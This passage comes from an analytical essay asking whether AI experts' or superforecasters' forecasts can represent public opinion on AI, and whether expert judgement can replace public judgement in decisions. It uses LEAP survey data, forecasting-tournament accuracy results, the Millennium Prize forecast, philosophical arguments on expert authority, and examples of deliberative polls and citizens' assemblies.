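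| Share of sales of newly approved US drugs from AI-discovered drugs, 2040 | 25% (10–50) | 45% (15–70) | 15% (7–30) |
| Share of US electricity used for AI, 2030 | 7% (5–10) | 6% (4–8) | similar to experts |
| Year when AI completes 8-hour software tasks 80% of the time | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |

No group's forecasts can reliably stand in for the public's. Superforecasters were closer to the public than experts were on autonomous vehicles, but much further away on drugs and software tasks.

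No single percentage correction would turn the experts' forecasts into the public's on all of these questions. The public's median was 60% of the experts' for both vehicles and drugs, and 56% for work hours. Applying a 60% correction to electricity would put the public's forecast at about 4%, when it was close to the experts' 7%. For AI-discovered drugs in 2027, the correction would lower the experts' estimate when it needed to be raised, because the public expected a 2.5% share and the experts 1.6%. Someone who had seen only the expert answers would not know which questions needed the correction.

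LEAP compared the public with experts on 68 forecasts that clearly implied faster or slower AI progress. The public expected less progress than experts in 71% of them and more in 21%, with no significant difference in the rest. Individual forecasts from the two groups still overlapped a lot. If one expert and one member of the public are drawn at random, the chance that the expert expects faster progress is on average 16 percentage points higher than the chance that the member of the public does, or 58% against 42% if ties are ignored.

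### The question that LEAP repeated

Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the institute repeated a question from its first wave, and it published the results in June. Respondents divided 100% among levels of impact that AI might have on society by 2040. Level 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards, level 8 a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. The average expected levels were:

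| Group | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The gap between experts and the public grew from 0.68 to 0.81, and the gap between superforecasters and the public doubled from 0.32 to 0.64. Suppose a pollster in 2026 had only the new expert figure and the gap from 2025. They would have estimated the public's answer as 8.06 − 0.68 = 7.38, which is too high by 0.13. Reusing the public's old answer would have been more accurate, too low by only 0.07. The same calculation with superforecasters would have had an error of 0.32.

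Individual forecasts also changed more than these averages did. Among participants in both waves, 15% raised their forecast by more than one level and 11% lowered it by more than one level, so most of the large changes cancelled out.

In the same wave, 68.4% of experts and 66.7% of the public expected AI to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships, compared with 50.9% of superforecasters. On problem-solving, 72.7% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters expected people to improve, but only 48.6% of the public did. The group closest to the public therefore changes between questions in a single survey.

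### Accuracy and representativeness

A forecast can be accurate, meaning close to what happens, without being representative, meaning close to what the public would have said. The best evidence on each group's accuracy comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and specialists made forecasts about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics in 2022. By the time the Forecasting Research Institute published its accuracy results in September 2025, the outcomes of 38 of the 172 questions were known.

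Superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own fields were almost equally accurate, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were 0.18 standard deviations apart. A comparison sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, about the gap between the 3rd and 50th percentiles.

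This accuracy gap is itself evidence against using the participants as a proxy. A score depends only on a person's answers and on what happened, so groups with such different scores must have given different answers. Their medians could still have been close, if lay answers were simply more scattered. The reverse inference fails, because groups with equal scores may have disagreed throughout. Experts and superforecasters had similar scores overall but gave very different probabilities to the AI progress that occurred:

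| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a mathematics benchmark | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Experts and superforecasters both underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more. On climate technology, the experts' greater optimism made them less accurate. They expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million. Different specialists answered the AI and climate questions, so this does not show that AI experts are optimistic about everything. But the results suggest caution about calling a group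 better informed because its forecasts were more accurate in one field.

Even the better groups did not forecast especially well. Individual participants were no more accurate than simple rules that predicted no change or extended the current trend. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, and there was weak evidence that these medians were more accurate than the no-change rule.

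The most accurate short-term forecasters did not agree about catastrophe, and the correlations between short-run accuracy and estimates of long-term risk were all close to zero. Short-run accuracy therefore gives readers little basis for choosing between the superforecasters' 0.38% chance of extinction from AI by 2100 and the AI experts' 3%.

A group can also forecast accurately while holding views that few others share. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that forecasters' median predictions for benchmarks related to AI research were mostly right. Three-quarters of these forecasters gave more than a 10% chance that human-level machine intelligence would lead to extremely bad outcomes, such as extinction. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, 38% gave such outcomes at least a 10% chance. The forecasters' accuracy is a reason to take their benchmark predictions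 seriously, but it does not make their level of concern typical, even among AI researchers.

### The Millennium Prize forecast

In August and September 2025, LEAP asked for the probability that AI would solve, or substantially assist in solving, a Millennium Prize Problem. These are seven famous mathematical problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each, and at that time mathematicians had solved only one. The panel's 277 participating experts answered:

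| By the end of | Median expert | Middle half of experts |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 3–20% |
| 2030 | 20% | 10–50% |
| 2040 | 60% | 30–81% |

The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public gave broadly similar forecasts. Optimistic respondents often cited the head of Google DeepMind, who said in January 2025 that his company was close to solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems. One expert countered by citing the president of the Clay institute, who said in June 2025 that AI was "very far away" from saying anything serious about them.

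AI then solved two of them in three months. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that in September 2026, OpenAI mathematicians used AI to show that the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can "blow up". On 20 November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Anthropic's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is about 17 million lines of code. Two organisations behind Lean, the software that checks such proofs, endorsed it the next day, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026).

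The event that most people would take the question to mean has happened, more than a year before the earliest deadline, but the resolution terms are stricter. The answer is "No" unless there are credible reports from the Clay institute that AI found a solution, or that people found one and testify to substantial help from AI. Help counts as substantial if most of a panel of five specialist mathematicians agree that the AI-assisted part is original, important and something people probably could not have produced without AI.

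The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (4 December 2026) calls the Riemann announcement "a moment of enormous historic significance". It also says that a rigorous human understanding of the proof will be hard to reach, and it defends taking time over the evaluation. Read loosely, the update may already be a credible report of a solution, but strictly speaking the institute has so far welcomed the announcement without accepting the solution.

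How credit is divided between Claude and Alpöge also affects which condition applies. Euronews' *AI just cracked the biggest maths problem of all time* (2026) describes Claude as having solved the problem, which would fit the first condition. Alpöge says he guided the search and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument, in which case the question would go to the five mathematicians. Either condition could easily lead to "Yes" before the end of 2027.

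Some respondents forecast when the prize would be awarded, although the resolution terms do not mention an award. Many of those with low forecasts pointed out that the Clay institute must wait at least two years after a solution is published before awarding the prize, and treated this as nearly ruling out the early dates. Someone who read the question this way in 2025 could have expected AI to solve a problem in 2026 and still have given a very low probability for 2027. A forecast of 3% could therefore reflect doubt about AI or knowledge of the prize rules.

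If LEAP resolves the question as "Yes" for 2027, experts who said 50% will score better than those who said 10%, but the result won't change what the 1,022 respondents, and the Americans they represent, believed in September 2025. Someone who knew in 2025 that the proof was coming would have answered 100%, which would have been a perfect forecast but would have missed the public's belief by about 90 percentage points. This one result also can't show that the median of 10% was unreasonable, since events with a 10% chance should happen one time in ten.

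### When a forecast is a guess about other people's answers

One LEAP question describes three levels of AI capability that the world might reach by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can do about half of freelance software jobs that take a skilled person eight hours. In the rapid scenario, it outperforms every freelance software engineer and compresses years of research into days, weeks or months. Respondents predicted what percentage of LEAP's experts would say in December 2030 that each scenario best matched reality.

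This is the question behind the 23% that the institute first reported as a probability. Critics objected that a predicted share of votes is something else, since two people can both answer 23% for opposite reasons:

- One is certain that the panel will split, with 23% choosing "rapid".
- The other sees a 23% chance of progress so obvious that everyone chooses "rapid", and otherwise expects nobody to.

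The first person thinks "rapid" has no chance of winning a majority, while the second gives it a 23% chance. The expected share is the average share of panelists who would choose "rapid" across all possible futures, weighted by each future's probability, so many different sets of beliefs can produce the same number. A respondent might also report something other than the expected share. Someone who saw a 51% chance of a unanimous "rapid" vote could reasonably answer 51%, or could answer 100% because that is the most likely result.

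The institute corrected both its report and its announcement, according to a comment under *Introducing LEAP*. Its question about the general level of AI progress has a practical advantage, since no official statistic measures that progress and a later vote gives the institute something to score. LEAP's 2026 question about artificial general intelligence (AGI) is better because it asks for an actual probability. The median expert gave an 80% chance that more than half the panelists will agree, before 2100, that AGI exists.

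The original wording matters even more when comparing experts with the public. The public's average for the rapid scenario was 26%, slightly higher than the experts' 23%, although the public expected slower progress on most other questions. The institute noted this contrast. The public was predicting what experts would say, which may explain it. Someone who expects little from AI but thinks of experts as enthusiasts would give a high answer. The 26% is a lay estimate of expert opinion and should not be reported as the public's own forecast of AI progress.

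### Percentages and odds

The answer format can affect an estimate far more than who gives it. In an experiment that the Forecasting Research Institute published in 2023, lay respondents who estimated the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage gave a median of 5%. Others, who saw the odds of rare events such as a lightning strike and then answered in the form "1 in X", gave a median of 1 in 15 million, which is smaller by a factor of 750,000.

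There is no strong reason to treat either figure as what the public really believes. People asked to write a percentage may treat 1% as about the lowest possible answer and 5% as a way of saying "very unlikely". The list of rare events makes tiny probabilities easier to express, but it may also lead people to think that a sensible answer should be tiny. In both cases, probably few respondents had a number in mind before they were asked.

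The lay median of 5% matches the AI researchers' median in the 2023 survey, where researchers also divided up percentage points. A newspaper could report this as agreement between experts and the public. If it used lay answers collected as odds, it could instead report that researchers were hundreds of thousands of times more worried. The two 5% figures are not comparable even though the formats match, because the expert and lay questions had different deadlines and assumptions. A fair test would give both formats to both groups. If switching to odds lowered experts' answers much less than the public's, no single correction could convert one group's answers into the other's.

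### Could experts predict what the public would say?

The discussion so far has used experts' own forecasts as a substitute for the public's. A pollster could instead ask experts to guess the public's answers. An expert who thinks AI will create jobs may still know that most people expect it to destroy them.

LEAP comes closest to forecasting public opinion when it asks experts what share of adults will report, in a survey, that they use AI at least daily for companionship, emotional support or similar purposes. The median expert predicted 15% by 2030, up from 6%. This survey question concerns what people do, and predicting what they fear or want may be a different skill.

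A proper test would cost little compared with most forecasting research. Before a national poll began, experts would predict the percentage of respondents giving each answer, and the institute could score the predictions within weeks. Pollsters and ordinary people should predict the same results for comparison, because knowing how a language model works may not help someone predict what the public thinks of it.

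The experts would also have to beat two simple methods. One is to use their own opinions as the estimate, which missed the public's answers by an average of 15.5 points on the six 2024 Pew questions discussed earlier. The other is to reuse the last poll. On the four Pew questions with figures for both 2024 and 2026, the public's answers moved by 1, 7, 5 and 0 points, an average of just over 3. That is about the margin of error in a poll of 1,000 people, so experts have little room to improve on an old poll when one exists.

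Experts' predictions of public opinion would be most useful for questions that nobody has yet put to the public, so a test of their accuracy should concentrate on those. It should include subjects such as jobs, where expert and public opinion are far apart, since almost any method would succeed where they agree. If the errors tended towards the experts' own views, that would suggest they were partly relying on their own opinions to guess the public's. An average error of 5 points across 40 new questions would be good evidence that these experts could predict this public's opinions, but little evidence that they could do so in another country or after an AI disaster had changed people's minds.

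## Whether expert judgement may replace public judgement in decisions

The argument for using experts as a proxy ends with the premise that experts have the authority to speak for the public where their answers match the public's, or where they know more. A decision about a risk depends partly on an estimate of that risk, but also on how much risk is acceptable, who should bear it and who has to agree to it first. Both versions of the premise leave out these other considerations.

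### The same 5% and opposite decisions

Suppose a region is considering an AI system to run its power grid. The system would save €100 million a year, but a serious failure would black out one district, Riverside, and cost €1 billion in repairs and lost business. The engineers who advise the region put the chance of such a failure at 5% a year, and so do residents in a representative poll.

The engineers recommend going ahead, because the expected loss is 5% of €1 billion, or €50 million, half of what the system would save. The residents count a blackout as three times as bad as its cost in money, because people who rely on medical equipment at home could die. The highest probability that each group will accept is:

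savings / (weight × cost)

The threshold is 10% for the engineers, whose weight is 1, and 3.3% for the residents, whose weight is 3. Both groups believe the probability is 5%, so they reach opposite decisions. A better forecast would make them agree only if it were below 3.3% or above 10%. The engineers' knowledge of grids is a good reason to use their 5% estimate, but it doesn't determine whether the weight should be 1 or 3.

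Even at the engineers' weight, the plan looks different from Riverside, which has 5% of the region's people and would get 5% of the savings:

| € million a year | Riverside | Everyone else | Whole region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savings | 5 | 95 | 100 |
| Expected loss | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Net | −45 | +95 | +50 |

The region could pay Riverside €50 million a year and still leave both sides better off on average. At the residents' weight, however, the expected loss is €150 million, more than the savings could cover. Compensating people also does not mean they have consented. A surgeon, for example, may not operate on a competent patient who refuses, even if the odds are good and the payment is generous.

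### The case for leaving it to experts

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2001) argues in *The Laws of Fear*, a review of Slovic's collected essays, that following public fears can lead to avoidable deaths. He describes a comparison of public and expert concerns that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) made in the late 1980s. The public's top health concerns included radioactive waste, nuclear accidents and hazardous waste sites, none of which the agency's experts rated as a high concern. The experts did give that rating to indoor radon and indoor air pollution, which the public ranked lowest. The EPA noted that its spending seemed to follow the public's priorities. Sunstein cites an estimate that moving money from small risks to large ones could save tens of thousands of lives, tens of billions of dollars, or both.

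Slovic defends lay judgement, arguing that ordinary people show a "rival rationality" when they weigh qualities such as dread and lack of choice as well as expected deaths. Sunstein replies that the experimenters chose these qualities and asked people to rate hazards on them, so people may have given bad ratings to whatever they already feared. He also points out that smoking ranked ninth among 90 hazards and marijuana 85th, although people choose to smoke both. A belief that tobacco kills far more people would explain the difference better than any of Slovic's qualities.

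That is a fair criticism of the evidence, but Sunstein's own explanation, that lay people mostly get the facts wrong, is also open to question, because lay estimates of annual deaths in the early hazard studies came fairly close to the technical ones. Sunstein relies on findings that people overestimate deaths from tornadoes, botulism and homicide and underestimate deaths from stroke, asthma and diabetes. People can make such mistakes and still get the broad order right, and he concedes that researchers had not worked out how much of the disagreement comes from errors and how much from values.

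Lay people may also see a danger without seeing the drawbacks of removing it. Sunstein takes an example from Howard Margolis, whose *A New Account of Expert/Lay Conflicts of Risk Intuition* disputes the idea that the public has a richer sense of risk. Parents in New York demanded the removal of asbestos from schools, although experts thought the risk was small. The parents changed their minds when the work closed the schools for weeks. Something similar could be true of AI, since the German public saw less benefit in it than experts did. But people may rate the benefits low because they expect them to go to someone else, not because they have overlooked them.

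Public answers about AI are also easy to dismiss as unstable, because lay estimates of extinction risk vary greatly with the answer format and many people are unsure what to think. Asking people more carefully takes time. The citizens' jury reported in The Irish Times' *Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector* (2025) had 24 members and met from September to December 2024 to consider only AI in healthcare. A regulator with a week to decide whether to allow a new model could not wait for such a jury.

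The philosopher Jason Brennan goes further than Sunstein and argues, in *The Right to a Competent Electorate* (2011), that people have a right not to have incompetent decisions forced on them when the stakes are high. If a jury ignores the evidence and convicts, its verdict has no authority, even if the defendant is guilty. Brennan thinks the same is true of an electorate, and would limit the vote to citizens who can show they are competent. Someone who accepted this could say that a poll of people who have never thought about AI should carry no weight in deciding how to govern it.

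Brennan's principle gives only limited support to letting AI experts decide, because it applies to how people reach a decision as well as to who they are. The typical expert in the German survey spent less than eight seconds on each rating, and a jury that spent so little time on each charge would fail Brennan's test, however qualified its members were. The principle also undermines the argument that experts may decide because their answers match the public's. Under the principle, a careless jury is at fault even when its verdict is correct, and the same reasoning applies to a careless panel of experts whose answers match public opinion.

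In a comment on a blog post at Econlib (2011), Brennan distinguishes the claim that experts should have power from the claim that incompetent people should not. He defends the second, under which some people would lose power but no one in particular would gain it. Anyone using that claim to argue for rule by AI researchers would also have to show that the researchers are competent to make the decision at hand, which might be about unemployment or policing.

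### "What makes you boss?"

David Estlund, the philosopher Brennan was answering, accepts that some political decisions are better than others and that some people are better at finding them. According to the political philosophy blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians, he denies only that knowing more justifies authority over those who know less. The blog gives the example of a dietitian who knows better than her brother-in-law what he should eat. She can advise him, but it would be absurd for her to claim the right to lock his fridge.

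Estlund uses the term "expert/boss fallacy" for the inference that whoever knows best may make the laws. In a 2006 exchange with the economist Bryan Caplan on Cato Unbound, he points out that, on this principle, whether Catholics were entitled to rule everyone else would depend only on whether Catholicism was true. Hardly anyone would accept this, and Estlund argues that replacing "Catholics" with "economists" doesn't improve the argument. He thinks expertise can justify authority only if a wide range of reasonable people could accept the claim to expertise, and he suspects that no ranking of citizens by political knowledge would meet that condition.

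Part of Estlund's reason is that experts differ from other people in ways that may distort their judgement. Caplan had adjusted his data on economists and the public for race, class, gender and religion. Estlund replies that we know to adjust for those factors only because of past experience, and that a reasonable person could suspect there are others.

Some likely distortions in expert judgement of AI risk are already known. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues cite research on earlier technologies in which experts were especially tolerant of risks from their own field, and warn that limiting debate to the most knowledgeable people could exclude those who see the most risk. Experts' views also differ by employer. In the Pew study, far fewer company experts than university experts doubted that companies would use AI responsibly. It isn't unreasonable for a resident to doubt that company researchers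 should decide how much AI risk is acceptable, even if all the researchers' forecasts are right.

Estlund's test rules out philosopher kings, but not necessarily central bankers or air-safety inspectors, who don't hold power simply because they know more than other people. A legislature gave them a limited job and can take it back. The region in the grid example could likewise let its engineers decide which failures are too likely, if an elected council had set the limit and could change it.

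Brennan's best reply is that voters need a justification too, because each vote is a small share of power over other people. He admits that restricting the vote would also be unjust, since some reasonable people would have good grounds to object, but he thinks it would be less unjust than letting incompetent people rule. No survey of AI attitudes can settle this disagreement about justice. Brennan's position still does not support the proxy argument, because he wants competent citizens to vote and does not suggest that a questionnaire sent to a profession could replace an election.

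*Authority and Expertise* raises a different objection, which does not depend on Estlund's test. On this view, obeying an expert makes sense because it makes up for one's own unreliability, but this works only if deciding to obey does not involve much the same problems. With AI risk it often would, because experts disagree so widely about catastrophe that a member of the public would have to choose whom to defer to. Choosing well between a safety researcher and a sceptical engineer takes much of the knowledge that the person was trying to do without. The problem is smaller where experts largely agree, as they may about how often a particular system makes mistakes.

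People can trust experts without wanting them to take the lead in governing AI. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) includes a survey of 734 people in French-speaking Switzerland. While 57% had high trust in universities and research institutes to develop and use AI responsibly, only 17% wanted independent bodies, such as expert committees and non-governmental organisations, to have the main responsibility for governing AI. The Swiss government was the most popular choice, at 31%, and 27% did not know.

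Sunstein would probably accept much of this. He calls experts who look only at the number of lives at stake "genuinely obtuse", and agrees that some deaths are worse than others and that regulation needs public trust. He concludes that governments should respond to people's values, not their errors. In the grid example, he would correct a resident who thought the risk was 50%, but would have no reason to correct one who still thought, on reflection, that a blackout was three times as bad as its cost in money.

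### Whether information brings the public to the expert view

Experts' answers might show what the public would think if it knew more. Testing this requires surveying a representative sample of the public before and after giving participants balanced information, with a control group that receives none, since opinion may shift anyway. Experts must also answer the same questions so that researchers can tell whether the public moved towards their views.

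Deliberative polls meet most of these conditions. A sample of the public reads briefing materials, discusses them in small groups, questions specialists and then answers a survey. In October 2025, 202 people from across the US and 52 from Colorado took part in Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*. They discussed a Colorado law on algorithms that make decisions about people, for example in hiring and housing. The organisers compared them with control groups of 273 and 67 people. If opinion is evenly split, comparing the groups' final answers could reliably detect only differences above about 9 percentage points nationally and 18 in Colorado. Comparing each person's answers before and after deliberation would usually be more precise.

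According to Stanford CDDRL, a research centre on democracy, one such poll on AI in the public sector asked participants about using AI to decide where to resettle refugees, in a welfare-to-work programme and in parole decisions. Learning about these uses made them more supportive overall of using AI in such decisions. Participants answered before and after, and there was a control group. This is probably a move towards the views of AI experts, who supported the use of AI more than the public did in the 2021 US survey. However, people can support using AI in parole decisions without becoming any less worried about where the technology is going.

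On existential risk, an audience at Harvard moved the other way. The event on 11 March 2026 began with a 13-minute talk by Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, based on his co-written book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A moderator then put counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions. Of about 180 people present, 89 completed matching surveys before and after, choosing one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies developed it largely unimpeded. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* gives these results:

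| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |
| Everyone (including one person who had heard nothing) | 89 | 33% | 7% | +6 |

The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9% after the event, further from the average of 16.2% that AI researchers gave to a similar question in 2023. Attendees with different levels of familiarity gave similar estimates beforehand, but afterwards the less familiar tended to give higher ones. The information therefore moved newcomers' estimates away from those of both the AI researchers and the attendees who described themselves as experts.

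Only two of the ten experts lowered their estimates, which is no evidence that experts in general would. There is better evidence that the experts were less easily persuaded. None of them raised their estimates, and the chance of that among ten random members of the 89 is about 1.5%. They had probably heard the arguments before.

The survey is weak evidence of how the public would react to the same information. The audience was self-selected, and 93% already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. About half of those present are missing from the matched results. If none of them changed their minds, the average rise in the room was closer to 3 points. The survey had no control group and no follow-up a month later. People answered straight after hearing Soares speak and may have wanted to agree with him. He is also one of the survey paper's two authors.

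Even so, the event supports one part of the case for experts. Sixty per cent of the newcomers changed their answer after about an hour, so their first answers were not firmly held. A different speaker might have moved their answers down just as easily. Sunstein warns that groups of people who already lean one way tend to become more extreme after talking to each other, and he does not exempt experts. What the public would think if it were informed therefore depends on who informs it. Deliberative polls deal with this by having outsiders check the briefing materials and by including specialists who disagree.

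Deliberation can also change the conditions that people set, which a single measure of support would not show. *People Shaping AI*, from Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, describes a November 2025 forum in which 503 people in the US and India discussed AI agents, systems that act on a user's behalf. Participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks. They were cautious about using them for medical and financial tasks, but were open to it with safeguards such as requiring the user to approve an action before it becomes final. Companies that build or use such agents, including Meta and Microsoft, were partners in the forum, although academics and civil-society groups checked the materials for balance.

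### Four ways to advise a decision-maker

The region deciding about its power grid could consult people in at least four ways.

| Option | What it can tell the council | What it cannot tell the council |
|---|---|---|
| Expert panel alone | How likely a failure is, how experts disagree, what would reduce the risk | How bad residents think a blackout is, or whether Riverside would agree |
| Representative poll | How many residents support the plan now, and how this varies between groups | Whether they would keep that view after learning more |
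| Deliberating sample of citizens | What residents recommend after hearing evidence, with reasons and conditions | Exactly what share of the whole region would agree |
| Expert probabilities with public judgements of acceptability | Whether the likely risk is above or below what residents will accept | Who should win if the region accepts the risk and Riverside does not |

An expert panel is quick and good enough for narrow technical questions, such as which of two backup systems fails less often. Of the four methods, only a poll measures current opinion across the region with a known margin of error, but it is much less precise about the people most exposed. A poll of 1,000 residents would include about 50 from Riverside, and the margin of error for that group would be roughly 14 points, so the council would need to survey more people there.

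Citizens' assemblies provide reasons and detailed proposals, but only from a few people who are willing to give up their time. For the Swiss assembly, the EPFL AI Center wrote to 7,000 randomly chosen addresses. Of the 734 people who completed the survey, 177 were available for four days, and 40 took part in November 2025. The volunteers were more likely than the other respondents to have a degree and less likely to be on the political right. A weighted draw reduced these differences, but it could not correct for other traits that make one person in forty willing to spend two weekends discussing AI. The participants made 20 proposals, including a federal AI office and support for people changing careers. The Irish health jury made 25 recommendations. Because both sets of proposals come from engaged citizens, they are more useful for designing policy than for estimating public opinion.

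Assemblies are nevertheless gaining political support. An Irish parliamentary committee recommended one on AI in June 2026, according to Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and the University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* reports a call for a permanent one in the UK. Landemore and Tang (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, propose a global one, independent of companies and governments. Anthropic and OpenAI had promised outside evaluators continuing access to their systems, but Landemore and Tang object that evaluators engaged by the companies, applying risk limits the companies define, will not reassure rival companies or governments. The objection to those limits would remain even if the evaluators measured the risk perfectly.

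Combining expert probabilities with public judgements of acceptability makes the best use of what each group knows. The council would first ask residents which failures matter to them, because engineers who count only blackouts longer than a day have already decided that shorter ones are tolerable. Residents would then say what probability they would accept, and with what safeguards, before hearing the experts' estimate, since they might otherwise choose a limit that fits it. The experts would separately estimate the probability of those failures as a range.

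Suppose the experts' estimates range from 2% to 8%. If 70% of citizens would accept a risk of 2% but only 35% would accept 5%, better forecasting is worth paying for because it could change the decision. If most would reject even 1%, no plausible forecast would make the plan acceptable to them, and the council should change the plan or drop it.

This method works less well for extinction. Experts' estimates are much further apart. People's estimates of the risk also depend on whether they state them as percentages or as odds, and the level of risk they consider acceptable may depend on this too.

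It also leaves Riverside's problem unsolved. A representative assembly of 40 would have two members from the district, and the other 38 could approve a risk that none of them would bear. The council would still need a separate answer from Riverside, through a local vote or a negotiated agreement, and would have to decide beforehand whether a refusal would be final.
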